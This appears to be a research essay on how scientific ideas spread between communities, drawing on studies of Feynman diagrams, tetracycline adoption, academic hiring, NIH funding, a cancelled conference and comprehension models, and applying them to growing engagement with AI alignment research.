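History gives a stronger reason to include sceptics in the model than the model's fit does. For several weeks, Oppenheimer held up Dyson's efforts to win over the institute, until Bethe intervened. In Moscow, the eminent theorist Lev Landau blocked discussion of the diagrams in his seminar and told an interested graduate student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions. Years later, Schwinger said disparagingly that the diagrams had "brought computation to the masses".

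Sceptics can stop an idea from spreading. In an invented community of 300 researchers that nobody joins or leaves, each adopter would convert 0.6 people a year if everyone were susceptible, and keeps using the idea for five years, so R₀ is 0.6 × 5 = 3. If 200 of the 300 are sceptics whom nobody can persuade, only a third of the people an adopter meets can be converted. Each adopter then produces 3 × 1/3 = 1 successor, just enough to keep the idea in use. With 240 sceptics, each adopter produces only 0.6 successors and the idea dies out.

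In general, an idea cannot grow in such a community once the share of sceptics exceeds 1 − 1/R₀. That is about 67 per cent when R₀ is 3, 85 per cent when it is 6.8 and 92 per cent when it is 12. The sceptics have the same mathematical effect as vaccinated people in an epidemic. But they hold an idea back less in a growing community, because newcomers arrive without having taken a side, and postwar physics had many newcomers.

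### Contact or a common cause

A good fit to an epidemic curve does not show that researchers learned an idea from each other. The sociologist Max Weber pointed out that when people in a street all put up their umbrellas at the start of a shower, they are responding to the rain, not to each other. Researchers who share a problem may likewise adopt the same tool at about the same time because they all need it.

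Independent decisions can produce the S-shaped adoption curve that people often read as a sign of contagion. Suppose that a technique gets steadily easier to learn, and that most researchers will put up with a moderate amount of difficulty, while a few will put up with much more or much less. Even if no researcher influences another, a few will adopt the technique early, many will adopt it in quick succession once it is easy enough, and the last few will adopt it late.

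In the 1950s the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel followed 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities as they began to prescribe tetracycline, a new antibiotic. Their book *Medical Innovation* became standard evidence that innovations spread through social ties. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) undermined that evidence by reanalyzing the data to test a rival explanation, the marketing campaign of Lederle, the first company to sell the drug. In the campaign's first year, Lederle had budgeted for two mailings a week to every doctor in the United States.

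Van den Bulte and Lilien counted the pages of tetracycline advertising in three medical magazines and added them to a month-by-month analysis of 121 of the doctors. They tried four measures of contagion, based on whom the doctors turned to for advice or discussion and on which doctors had similar sets of contacts. Without the advertising data, all four seemed to matter, and the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with the most exposure to earlier adopters as for a doctor with none. Once the analysis included advertising, none of the four was statistically significant, but Lederle's advertising was.

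Despite the reanalysis, the doctors may still have influenced one another. Advertising and the number of colleagues already prescribing the drug rose together, with correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, so a modest effect of either would be hard to separate from the effect of the other. The doctors' own recollections suggest that salesmen and colleagues mattered at different stages. Far more doctors credited salesmen than colleagues with first interesting them in the drug (57 per cent against 7), but colleagues were the most common last source of information before they adopted it.

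Other studies also suggest that contact has a small effect. In *Social Contagion and Innovation*, Burt (1987) concluded from the same data that contagion was not the dominant factor. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of physicians in Manhattan, did find that contagion persisted after controlling for marketing and several other influences, but it increased the effect of marketing by only about 11 per cent.

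Tetracycline is a poor guide to the spread of techniques that take skill, however. It belonged to a familiar family of drugs, so doctors who had prescribed the older antibiotics had nothing to learn. It also had fewer side effects than its rivals at the same price, and doctors could see within days whether it had worked. Van den Bulte and Lilien show that one cannot infer spread through contact from the shape of an adoption curve, and this applies to the curves for Feynman diagrams too. Whether people need teachers to learn a skill is a separate question that requires other evidence.

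### Evidence that isolates contact

The best evidence that contact spreads ideas comes from cases in which interest is the same but contact varies. In Collins's study of laser builders, all of the laboratories wanted a TEA laser. Several tried to build one without help and failed, and the ones that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one. Shared interest explains why the laboratories tried, but not why visits helped some of them succeed.

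In a later case, physicists at Moscow State University reported that a sapphire crystal, once set vibrating, rang far longer than any in the West. Western groups tried to reproduce the result, but the Moscow team used methods that were hard to put into words, such as hanging the crystal from a Chinese silk thread lubricated with pig grease. The Western attempts succeeded only after a group from Glasgow had visited Moscow and a member of the Moscow team had visited Glasgow.

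The history of Feynman diagrams offers weaker evidence of the same kind. A graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania wanted to write a dissertation that required the diagrams. Detailed instructions were already in print, but Fritz Rohrlich, one of the first physicists Dyson had taught at the institute, advised the student to choose another topic or leave graduate school, because nobody from the Princeton network worked nearby. This is only one case of interest without contact, and the advice shows what Rohrlich believed, not whether the student could have managed alone.

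The Soviet Union looks like an imperfect natural experiment on the role of teachers. The Cold War ended informal communication between American and Soviet physicists a few months before Feynman and Dyson introduced the diagrams. Soviet physicists began using them at roughly the pace of other countries only after long visits resumed in the mid-1950s. But a lack of teachers cannot explain the whole delay, because the isolation had also restricted access to the idea itself, and Landau's hostility separately held Soviet physicists back.

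Kaiser's evidence includes the drawings themselves, whose style can show who taught the person who drew them. Physicists at different universities added lines, dropped arrows and changed labels to suit their own calculations, and students drew diagrams that resembled their teachers'. Diagrams from Cornell looked more and more like one another and less like those from Columbia, Rochester or Chicago. A common need for the technique would explain why all these students used diagrams, but not why they copied the local style.

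In *Marginalized and Overlooked?*, Cheng and Weinberg (2021) looked for contact on a larger scale by measuring how far US biomedical researchers were from the people who introduced a new idea. They searched the titles and abstracts in MEDLINE, a database of some 30 million articles, for words and short phrases that first appeared between 1980 and 2008. They kept the most heavily used 0.01 per cent for each year, which included "polymerase chain reaction". They counted researchers as potential adopters of an idea if they had already published on at least one of the same subjects as its originators.

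Distance here means the number of co-authorship links between two people. A researcher who had written a paper with one of the originators was at distance one, a co-author of that researcher was at distance two, and so on. Cheng and Weinberg measured distance using only papers from the year the idea appeared and the two years before, then looked for adoption over the following five years, so the later adoption could not have created the links. When counting adoption, they ignored any paper written with one of the originators, since a co-author might put the new term in a title without being able to use the idea alone.

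Adoption declined with distance and was extremely low among researchers many links away. This pattern would be expected if ideas spread through contact, but also if shared interests explained adoption, because coauthors tend to care about the same things. Having published on one common subject is a loose test of shared interest.

Cheng and Weinberg's comparison of male and female scientists separates the two explanations somewhat better. Most of the ideas had several originators, so the nearest originator of the same idea might be a woman for one potential adopter and a man for another. This let the researchers compare how people responded to the same idea, while controlling for distance and each person's general readiness to adopt ideas. At short distances, people were less likely to adopt an idea when the nearest originator was a woman, and this was especially true of men. Neither the idea's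 merits nor a general lack of interest in new ideas can explain the difference, so it seems to matter who the nearest originator is.

Women were also less well connected. Weinberg's university, Ohio State, reported that this explained about 32 per cent of the difference in adoption between ideas from mostly male and mostly female teams. The other 68 per cent arose because ideas from mostly female teams were adopted less even at the same distance in the network. Personal contact may spread an idea quickly, but people may still overlook good ideas from those they take less seriously.

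The study has limits that matter for alignment. It covers only very successful ideas, and it excludes pairs of researchers who are not linked by any chain of co-authors, so it cannot show how an idea crosses between communities that have never worked together. It also detects only whether a term appears in a title or abstract, which does not prove that the idea was used. Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, traced nearly 60,000 new ideas and attributed their spread to social factors combined with the intellectual structure around the ideas, so contact between researchers is unlikely to be the whole explanation even where it matters.

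### Contact in alignment research

Mechanistic interpretability should be a good place to look for this kind of spread because it is partly a craft. A researcher has to choose which parts of a network to examine, then decide whether a neat explanation is true or merely fits the examples they tried. An experienced mentor can watch a newcomer make these choices and correct mistakes. A tutorial can set out the standard steps, as Dyson's articles did.

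When researchers publish their code, they also publish many details they never thought to mention, which neither Dyson nor the laser builders could do. For the laser, one such detail was the position of the capacitor. A newcomer who runs the same code on the same model starts with a working copy, so interpretability methods should depend less on personal contact than lasers did. But a newcomer still can't learn from the code which questions are worth asking or when to distrust an answer.

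The evidence on how the method reached natural language processing is suggestive but ambiguous. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that academics there adopted the method partly because students wanted advisers. If so, younger researchers took it up first, as they did with Feynman diagrams. But here the students seem to have brought the topic to their professors, and they wanted to work on it before they had found anyone at their university to teach them. Their interest must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from reading or from friends. A teacher may then have helped them develop the skill, much as the doctors in Illinois heard about tetracycline from salesmen and then checked with colleagues.

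If natural language processing researchers are right that the newcomers keep rediscovering their methods, then those methods are failing to spread in the opposite direction. The methods had already been published, and a newcomer with an adviser from that field would probably have heard of them, but one who had learned the subject from other alignment researchers might not have. The newcomers may also have missed the earlier papers because those papers used different terms. A history like Kaiser's that recorded who taught each author and which software they started with could distinguish between these explanations.

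Contact between researchers can change what they want to work on, as well as teach them methods. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, describes a possible example in his post *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*. The researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a talk at OpenAI about situational awareness, which is an AI system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. Afterwards Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, began to take the idea seriously. Ngo's impression is that this was one of the main reasons Sutskever moved into alignment research.

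This is one colleague's impression of Sutskever's motives. Ngo writes that the change came after the talk but doesn't quite say that the talk caused it, and Sutskever was unusually well placed to notice the same thing in OpenAI's own models. If Ngo is right, a single conversation with the right person can matter more than many ordinary adoptions, which an average such as R₀ would not reflect. But Ngo also thinks that Sutskever's later alignment research stayed within machine learning's usual way of framing problems, so one talk may interest someone in a problem without teaching them how the people who posed it think.

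### Predictions for alignment research

If a lack of personal contact limits the spread of alignment methods, the number of machine learning researchers who take up a method each year should depend on how many people can teach it. In the epidemic model, the two are proportional while many potential users remain, so twenty active teachers should produce about twice as many new users a year as ten. New users should also cluster around people who already use the method. If two departments have the same access to the papers but only one has such a person, that department should produce more new users, which is why mentoring programmes and faculty hiring could matter so much.

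These teachers would need to have used the method themselves. Someone who can explain why a method is important but has never used it would be like the go-betweens who knew all the details of the laser, and would probably attract interest without producing many users. This prediction is strongest for work that depends on judgement and weakest for methods that researchers can download and run, since a good software library might replace much of the teaching.

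Use should also grow fastest among graduate students and postdocs. In *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, a later study of biomedical researchers, Cheng and Weinberg (2024) found that young researchers were more open to new ideas and that young originators tended to be close to them in the network. Young originators' ideas were therefore adopted at the highest rate at short distances, while mid-career researchers' ideas did best at longer distances because those researchers held more central positions. An alignment method devised by a doctoral student may thus spread quickly among the student's friends but still need a better-connected colleague to reach people none of them have met.

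## Spread through hiring, funding and conferences

Someone who can teach a technique still needs a job and funding for students. Universities, companies, funders and conference organisers make the decisions about jobs and funding, often without any particular technique in mind. On the institutional account, ideas spread to the places where jobs and money are available. A department that hires a specialist gets research in that specialist's field, and a funder that sets money aside for a subject gets more people working on it.

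An idea can become more common in a community because members take it up, or because people who already use it join while others leave. Suppose that 2 per cent of a community use an idea, that 5 per cent of its members leave each year, and that 20 per cent of newcomers use it. If the community stays the same size and nobody changes their habits, about 6 per cent will use the idea after five years and 9 per cent after ten. If the community also grows by a fifth every year, about 14 per cent will use it after five years, because more of its members are new.

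These numbers are invented, but they show why hiring changes a growing field faster than a stable one. They also show that the number of users can rise without anyone persuading the field's established researchers.

### Ideas that arrive with new professors

The Princeton postdocs were able to take Feynman diagrams to other universities because those universities hired them. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, looked for the same process in computer science. They had the employment histories of 5,032 professors at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. To test whether ideas arrive with new staff, they used the 2,583 professors for whom they also had publication lists, which contained 200,476 papers in total.

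They followed five topics. Deep learning and quantum computing are the best known. The other three are topic modelling, which finds the subjects that run through a large collection of texts; incremental computation, which updates a result when the input changes, without redoing the whole calculation; and mechanism design, which devises rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested people to a good outcome. Experts in each topic supplied between 7 and 56 keywords. The researchers searched the papers' titles for these keywords and checked by hand that each paper was relevant.

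The researchers considered a department to have adopted a topic when one of its professors first published on it. They attributed the adoption to hiring if that professor was new, had already worked on the topic, and continued to do so. They also counted work published up to two years after the appointment as earlier work, since papers from a previous job can take that long to appear. They did not attribute the adoption to hiring if an existing professor had turned to the topic.

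Morgan and colleagues found 241 adoptions, of which 88, or 37 per cent, came through hiring. Some of these would have occurred by chance, because professors publish on many topics and a new hire will sometimes happen to be the first in the department to have worked on one of them. To estimate how often this happens, they ran a permutation test. They kept the years in which each professor had published but shuffled the papers' titles at random, which broke any connection between a person and a topic. They repeated this many times and counted how many adoptions seemed to come through hiring in the shuffled data.

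| Topic | Papers found | Share of adoptions through hiring | Share expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 122 | 48% | 21% | 0.01 |
| Incremental computation | 71 | 39% | 20% | 0.01 |
| Topic modelling | 217 | 35% | 23% | 0.01 |
| Quantum computing | 167 | 32% | 22% | 0.01 |
| Deep learning | 1,116 | 35% | 34% | 0.34 |

For four of the topics, the share of adoptions that hiring accounts for is 10 to 27 percentage points higher than chance would produce. This excess is better evidence for the role of hiring than the headline figure of 37 per cent. The excess may be too low, because a search of titles misses relevant papers, and an adoption counts as hiring only if the search finds at least two, one from around or before the time of the appointment and one from later.

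Deep learning shows almost no excess. Morgan and colleagues suggest that their incomplete data may have hidden a real effect, or that deep learning is too broad a topic for the test. They also suggest that deep learning was so popular that existing professors took it up without waiting for a specialist to join them. If so, hiring matters most for specialised subjects that few people would take up unprompted. Most alignment research is probably more like mechanism design than deep learning in this respect, though RLHF shows that an alignment method can also spread among researchers who already have jobs.

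The test cannot show why a department hired the person it did. Its professors may have decided that quantum computing was important and then looked for someone who could do it. In that case, they changed their minds before the hire.

### Prestige in a simulated network

In 81 per cent of the hiring adoptions, the new professor had moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. This roughly matches academic hiring in general, where earlier studies found that only 9 to 14 per cent of professors work at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them. In computer science, just 18 of the 205 departments trained half of all the professors.

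Morgan and colleagues simulated how this imbalance could affect the spread of ideas. They defined a department's prestige by its ability to place its graduates as professors elsewhere. Each simulation began with an idea in one department. Whenever a department adopted the idea, each of its graduates who was a professor in another department gave that department one chance to adopt it too, with probability p. The simulation ended when no more departments adopted the idea.

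An idea with a high p usually spread widely, though it took longer from some places than from others. An idea with a lower p went much further if it began at a prestigious university. The researchers summarised the trade-off in a formula:

p* = −p / log(1 − d).

Here d is 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth of departments, 0.2 for the next tenth and so on. Two ideas with the same p* reach about the same share of departments. To spread as far as an idea from the top tenth, an idea from the fifth tenth therefore needs a p about 6.6 times as high, and an idea from the ninth tenth needs one about 22 times as high. Since no probability can exceed 1, an idea from the ninth tenth cannot match one from the top tenth whose p is greater than about 0.05. These multiples are rough because the formula only approximates the simulations.

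According to the paper, even the best ideas from the lowest-ranked universities are unlikely to reach the whole network. Morgan was too optimistic about these universities in CU Boulder's *How ideas go viral in academia*, saying that a high-quality idea from the bottom of the hierarchy has "as good a chance" of crossing the network as one from the top.

One version of the model also let ideas jump between departments that hiring did not connect, to represent spread through papers, conferences and word of mouth. These jumps helped ideas from the least prestigious universities a little, but the most prestigious kept most of their advantage. However, each department got at most one such jump, which seems low given how much its professors might publish or say at conferences. The simulations show how ideas would spread if hiring is the main route, but they cannot establish whether it is.

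In the model, an idea's "quality", p, measures only how easily it passes from one department to another, so a false idea that is catchy could have a higher p than a true one that is hard to understand. If hiring works as the model assumes, a single alignment researcher in a department that trains many future professors could matter more than several in departments whose graduates seldom become professors.

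### The price of changing direction

Professors can keep their posts for decades, so an organisation that wants quick results may prefer to pay existing researchers to change subject. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) does this with targeted calls, which set aside roughly $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic such as paediatric brain tumours. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) describes a study of how scientists respond to these calls.

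He first compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH budget. The winners published more than the losers and wrote papers closer to the topic of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years. The money changed what scientists did, but apparently only for about as long as it would take to spend it and publish the results.

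He then used scientists' decisions about whether to apply to infer how much money it would take to get them to change subject. The more often they pass up well-funded calls that are far from their previous work, the more money it would take. Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change subject by 30 per cent, measured by the difference between their new project and their earlier work. Changes of this size are common in his data, but the sum is far larger than any usual NIH grant.

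The exact cost of getting scientists to change research direction is uncertain. The abstract of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) states only that even a small change takes a substantial amount of money. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), states that a change of one standard deviation, which Myers calls "a qualitatively small difference", requires four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

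Scientists are more likely to apply for funding when a call offers more money, but how closely the topic matches their past work matters far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for this similarity has about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. Targeted funding therefore seems to go mostly to people who already work on similar topics.

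Myers also found that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, whose extra output could more than repay the extra cost. But if a funder hopes to convert distant researchers, a call close to their current work will attract many of them and change that work very little, while a call far from it will attract hardly any. Myers points out that funders pay scientists to produce research and almost never just to learn a new subject, though the learning may be why changing subjects is expensive.

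It may cost less to move machine learning researchers to a new topic than biomedical researchers. Someone who studies why language models make mistakes could use much the same computers, software and students to study why the models deceive people. A move into agent foundations would require different mathematics and probably different colleagues, so its cost might be closer to that of a move in biomedicine.

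### A conference that did not take place

Researchers were able to test whether a few days of conference talks make any difference because of a cancelled meeting. In August 2012, the American Political Science Association called off its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to begin, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already complete, so researchers could later find out what had happened to the papers that would have been presented.

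De Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, compared these papers with those from the three previous years. To account for other changes over time, they subtracted the corresponding change at the Midwest Political Science Association's meeting, a similar conference that went ahead. Their sample contained 29,142 papers.

Four years later, 14.5 per cent of the papers from the cancelled meeting had at least one citation. The researchers estimated that the cancellation reduced this share by 5.7 percentage points, so about 20 per cent would have been cited if the conference had gone ahead. By this estimate, the conference raises a paper's chance of being cited by about 40 per cent. That is much larger than the gains in the Twitter trials, but those trials measured the average number of citations to published articles. Most of the political science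 papers were drafts that nobody ever cited, so even a small absolute gain is a large percentage increase.

The effect on a paper's chance of getting five or more citations is also less certain. After four years, the estimate was not statistically significant. When the researchers limited the two-year comparison to closely matched papers, they found significant effects only if they also compared papers by the same author.

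De Leon and McQuillin think that presenting a paper mostly helps its author to improve and finish it. The cancellation of the meeting reduced citations from participants and from outsiders by about the same proportion, roughly 45 per cent. If conferences worked mainly by advertising papers to the people in the room, the lost citations should have come mostly from other participants. Participants could also still see which papers existed, because the association had posted them printed programmes. Papers from the cancelled meeting were less likely to appear online at all, and the benefit of presenting was clearest for authors with little or moderate experience. Better-known authors did seem to gain some citations from people in the same session, which looks more like advertising.

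The cancellation also made people due to attend 16 per cent less likely to write a paper with another participant later, and their new collaborations tended to form within existing cliques. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports an estimate that 76 papers were never written as a result. However, De Leon and McQuillin report that participants did not produce fewer papers overall once quality was taken into account, so some may have written other papers instead.

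The effect on cliques is probably the most relevant to alignment, because a conference can introduce people who would otherwise keep working with those they already know. But everyone at this conference worked in political science or a closely related field, and they had all chosen to come. The study therefore cannot show how many machine learning researchers would attend a session on alignment, or what they would do afterwards.

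### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. This is an extreme version of the idea that fields change as newcomers replace established researchers. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin write that there is only weak evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices do. They tested whether Planck was nevertheless right about more ordinary research.

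"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examined the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61. The study used keywords and the words in titles and abstracts to identify the small subfields each scientist had worked in, then compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived. Because it did not define a subfield by who cited or worked with whom, the study could track researchers who shared the dead scientist's interests but had never written a paper with them.

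After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The increase grew over time, and after five years it offset the fall. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited. They dealt with the subfield's central questions, but drew on newer work from elsewhere and mostly did not build on the dead scientist's work.

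Most of the new authors were outsiders to the subfield, but they were not necessarily new to science, whereas Planck would have expected them to be young. Their total output did not rise, so they had apparently moved from other subjects. This is striking given the NIH study, because nobody had offered these scientists millions of dollars to move. Perhaps they moved because they did not have to give up what they knew. They brought ideas from their old fields to the main questions of the new one, which may be easier than starting again with the approach of the people already there.

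It is harder to explain why outsiders had stayed away while these scientists were alive. Few of the 452 scientists had held formal power over the field. In the five years before they died, only three had sat on NIH funding panels and three others had edited journals. The growth was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Entry also seemed weaker where the remaining researchers were a close-knit group, or where the dead scientist's collaborators had influence over grants and journals. These last two patterns are only correlations, and many of the differences are not statistically significant.

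Alignment has some of the same features, including close networks, shared jargon and a strong reliance on reputation. Krueger suspects that staying out of academic venues protects alignment researchers from competition, which would be consistent with this. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and suggest that some gatekeeping may help a young field by letting it build on shared assumptions. An alignment researcher could reasonably argue that the field still needs that protection, though the argument is weaker if they also want outsiders to join.

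### Programmes and venues for alignment

Alignment organisations and their supporters now use most of these methods. MATS, a research training programme, gives aspiring alignment researchers experienced mentors for a few months. Participants get practice and feedback, which matter if research skill is partly tacit, and meet potential employers. This can increase both the number of people able to do alignment research and the number employers are willing to hire.

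The obvious way for organisers to evaluate such a programme is to count how many alumni go on to work in the field, but this figure is hard to interpret. People who apply for alignment training already want to work on alignment, and organisers accept the applicants they think most promising, so many alumni might have found such work anyway. It would be more informative to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, much as Myers compared winners and losers of equal quality.

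The number of programme alumni in alignment jobs measures the growth of the alignment community, not engagement by researchers outside it. An alumnus who joins an alignment non-profit adds to that community, while one who becomes a machine learning professor can introduce the subject to a department where nobody worked on it and can then train students there. A programme could therefore place fewer alumni in alignment organisations and still do more to reach mainstream machine learning.

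The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which awards research grants. Grants can reach established researchers who would never apply to a training programme because they have jobs, students and projects of their own, but only if those researchers apply. If scientists respond to these grants as they do to NIH calls, most applicants will be people whose work is already close to alignment. A list of successful projects from many universities would not show that the grants had brought new researchers into the field, since the people running them might have been working on alignment all along. Showing that would require comparing each recipient's publications from before the grant with those from after it ended.

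Experience in the life sciences suggests that a funder could make the move into alignment easier by asking specialists in cryptography or game theory to apply their own methods to an alignment problem, without expecting them to master the field's literature first. They might instead solve a neighbouring problem that suits their methods better. Somebody who knows alignment well would have to work with them, or at least be able to tell whether they had solved the intended problem.

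Presenting at a large conference is easier for researchers than changing subject. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the big general conferences in the field, had a special track for alignment at its 2026 meeting. In such a track, organisers can choose reviewers who understand the subject, and authors can get credit that universities recognise. It also puts alignment researchers in the same building as thousands of other researchers. But if the sessions attract only people who already work on alignment, the track will mainly help its authors finish their papers, as the political science meeting seems to have done.

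A journal dedicated to alignment could make an academic career in the field less risky. Academics need publications that hiring and promotion committees will count, and a specialist journal can publish work too unusual for general venues. But if all the reviewers knew the field's vocabulary, researchers could publish without explaining their work to anyone outside it. Whether outsiders engaged with the journal would depend largely on whether its editors invited some of them to review.

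AI companies can act faster than any of these. A company can hire an alignment researcher or move an existing engineer to an alignment team without waiting for a professor to retire, and it can reassign them just as quickly. Its employees can also try a method on the newest models. But when a company hires a new graduate who would otherwise have become a professor, a university loses someone who might have trained many more researchers. The simulations of university hiring leave out this effect.

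Training programmes are better suited to newcomers, while grants and general conferences have a better chance of reaching established outsiders. If the field is growing quickly, training newcomers is a reasonable substitute for persuading established researchers. Most of the early American users of Feynman diagrams, for example, were still graduate students or postdocs. Training takes several years to work, because the newcomers have to find posts and stay in them. In the meantime, students may also influence senior researchers, as they seem to have done when natural language processing researchers took up interpretability.

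### What should happen when funding ends

If ideas spread mainly through institutions, engagement with alignment should follow jobs and grants, with a delay. Departments that hire someone who works on alignment should start publishing on it soon afterwards, while departments with the same access to papers but no such hire should not. This difference should be clearest for specialised work such as agent foundations. It should be barely noticeable for methods that become as popular as deep learning, because existing professors will adopt them anyway.

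Engagement should also fall when funding does. If the NIH pattern holds, established researchers who take an alignment grant will publish more on the subject for four or five years, then drift back towards their earlier subjects. People with permanent posts in alignment should drift less, because their jobs do not end when a grant does and they can keep training students. A funder who wants lasting engagement might therefore do better to fund one professorship than several short projects with the same total cost.

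A grant could still have a lasting effect if it taught researchers something they wanted to keep using. They would then continue to publish on alignment after it ended, and colleagues who never received such a grant would start to join them. If neither happens within a few years, the funder has probably paid for some alignment research without changing what its recipients want to work on.

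## How differences in language and concepts slow the spread

Hiring and grants can bring alignment and machine learning researchers into the same department without helping them understand each other. On this account, the main obstacle to spreading an idea is that people in other fields don't understand it well enough to apply it in their own. Even an idea that is easy to find and well funded may fail to spread for this reason.

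Someone who lacks comprehension might follow every sentence of a paper and still not see what problem it addresses. This differs from a lack of tacit knowledge, which kept some physicists from copying the TEA laser even though they knew what it was and why they wanted one.

In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Richard Ngo recalls that giving an AI system an instruction in ordinary language often made no sense to machine learning researchers. They expected developers to set a system's goal with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, so they didn't see how an English sentence could be a goal. Ngo uses "ontology" to mean the basic concepts a community uses to state its problems.

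### A model of comprehension

The economists Berkes and Gaetani (2026), in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, built a mathematical model of how comprehension limits the spread of ideas such as X-ray crystallography, which physicists developed to study crystals and biologists later used to work out the structure of DNA.

In the model, comprehension depends on scientific distance, knowledge depth and the accessibility of the language. Scientific distance is how much the reader's field differs from the idea's home field in its aims, methods, background knowledge and terms. Knowledge depth is how far the idea lies from basic, self-evident principles. Of these three factors, the idea's authors can choose only how accessible their language is.

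Plainer language has a benefit and a cost. It helps readers in distant fields, which Berkes and Gaetani call the bridging effect. But it also leaves out precision and technical detail that people need in order to use the idea, and this dilution effect reduces comprehension for everyone. They combine the two in one equation:

Γ = ζ − λk^ψ a^(−φ) i − ηka.

Γ is the reader's comprehension, from 0 to 1, and i is the distance, from 0 in the home field to 1 in the most distant field. k is depth and a is accessibility. The constant ζ is how well people would comprehend a self-evident idea, and λ, ψ, φ and η are positive constants that set the strengths of the effects. The second term is the loss from distance, which shrinks as the language gets plainer. The third term is the loss from dilution, which grows as the language gets plainer and is the same at every distance.

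Researchers differ in how well they need to understand an idea before they can use it. In the model, each researcher adopts an idea if their comprehension of it reaches a personal threshold. These thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of a field that adopts the idea equals Γ.

Suppose that ζ = 1, λ = 0.6, η = 0.1, and both k and φ are 1. The equation becomes Γ = 1 − 0.6i/a − 0.1a, and three equally large fields would adopt the idea at these rates:

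| Language | Home field (i = 0) | Neighbouring field (i = 0.5) | Distant field (i = 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical (a = 1) | 90% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Plainer (a = 2) | 80% | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| Plainest (a = 3) | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

Rewriting the paper in plainer language loses 10 per cent of readers in the home field and gains 20 per cent of those in the distant one. Simplifying it again loses another 10 per cent at home and gains none in the distant field, because the missing detail now hinders distant readers as much as the easier wording helps them.

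The authors may still prefer the technical version. Promotion committees and reviewers mostly come from an author's own field, so adopters there may be worth more to the author. If an adopter in the neighbouring field counts for half as much as one at home, and an adopter in the distant field for a quarter, then with 100 researchers in each field the technical version scores 90 + 30 + 7.5 = 127.5 and the plainer one 80 + 32.5 + 12.5 = 125. The authors therefore choose the technical version, although the plainer one would have 15 more adopters.

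Greater depth strengthens both effects, and the constant ψ determines which grows faster. If ψ is less than 1, dilution grows faster, so the authors' best choice of language becomes more technical as the idea gets deeper. In the example, if ψ is 0.5 and the depth doubles, the level of accessibility that wins the most adopters overall falls from 1.73 to 1.46. Average adoption falls from 65 to 42 per cent, even if the authors choose the best level in each case.

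The model would explain why outsiders find alignment researchers' writing obscure, without supposing that they write badly. If their jobs and reputations depend on other alignment researchers, they gain by writing for those colleagues. In the model, authors publish only one version of their work. They could also write a plain summary, but that takes time, and Berkes and Gaetani note that simple explanations work less well as ideas get more complex.

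### Four decades of biomedical abstracts

Berkes and Gaetani tested the model on PubMed, a database of biomedical publications. They searched abstracts for medical terms that first appeared between 1980 and 2009, such as "leptin" and "exome sequencing", and found about 42,000 that at least three later papers used within ten years.

They measured things that should affect comprehension or follow from it, because they could not observe comprehension directly. They measured depth by how narrowly the researchers who introduced a term had specialised in the previous five years, and accessibility by the share of common words in the first abstracts to use the term. To measure how broadly a term spread, they used a language model to represent each abstract as a point in space, with similar abstracts close together, and calculated the typical distance between the first papers and the later ones.

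All three changed as the model predicts. Between 1980 and 2009, the researchers who coined new terms became more specialised, the share of common words in their abstracts fell by about 4 percentage points, and the breadth of adoption fell by about half a standard deviation. When Berkes and Gaetani replaced the real adopters with random papers from the same years and subjects, the distances rose slightly, so adoption did not narrow just because biomedical papers had become more alike.

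Terms in plainer abstracts also spread more broadly. An abstract one standard deviation plainer than average went with a spread 0.19 standard deviations broader, or about 0.12 among terms from the same year and subject. The link with depth was weaker, with one standard deviation more depth going with a spread about 0.05 standard deviations narrower.

These effects are too small to explain most of the decline in how far new biomedical terms spread. Even if plainer language causes broader adoption, a fall of 4 percentage points in common words would account for only about 11 to 18 per cent of the decline, depending on the estimate used. Changes in depth would add little.

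Berkes and Gaetani's best evidence comes from following the same term into different fields. An abstract's words can be familiar in one field and strange in another, so they measured its accessibility separately for each field. When accessibility to a field was one standard deviation higher, the chance that at least one paper there would use the term rose by more than 5 percentage points. Because this compares a term with itself, it can't be explained by some ideas being more general or better than others. But a field may share an abstract's vocabulary because it already works on the same problem, and the controls for subject are probably too broad to rule this out.

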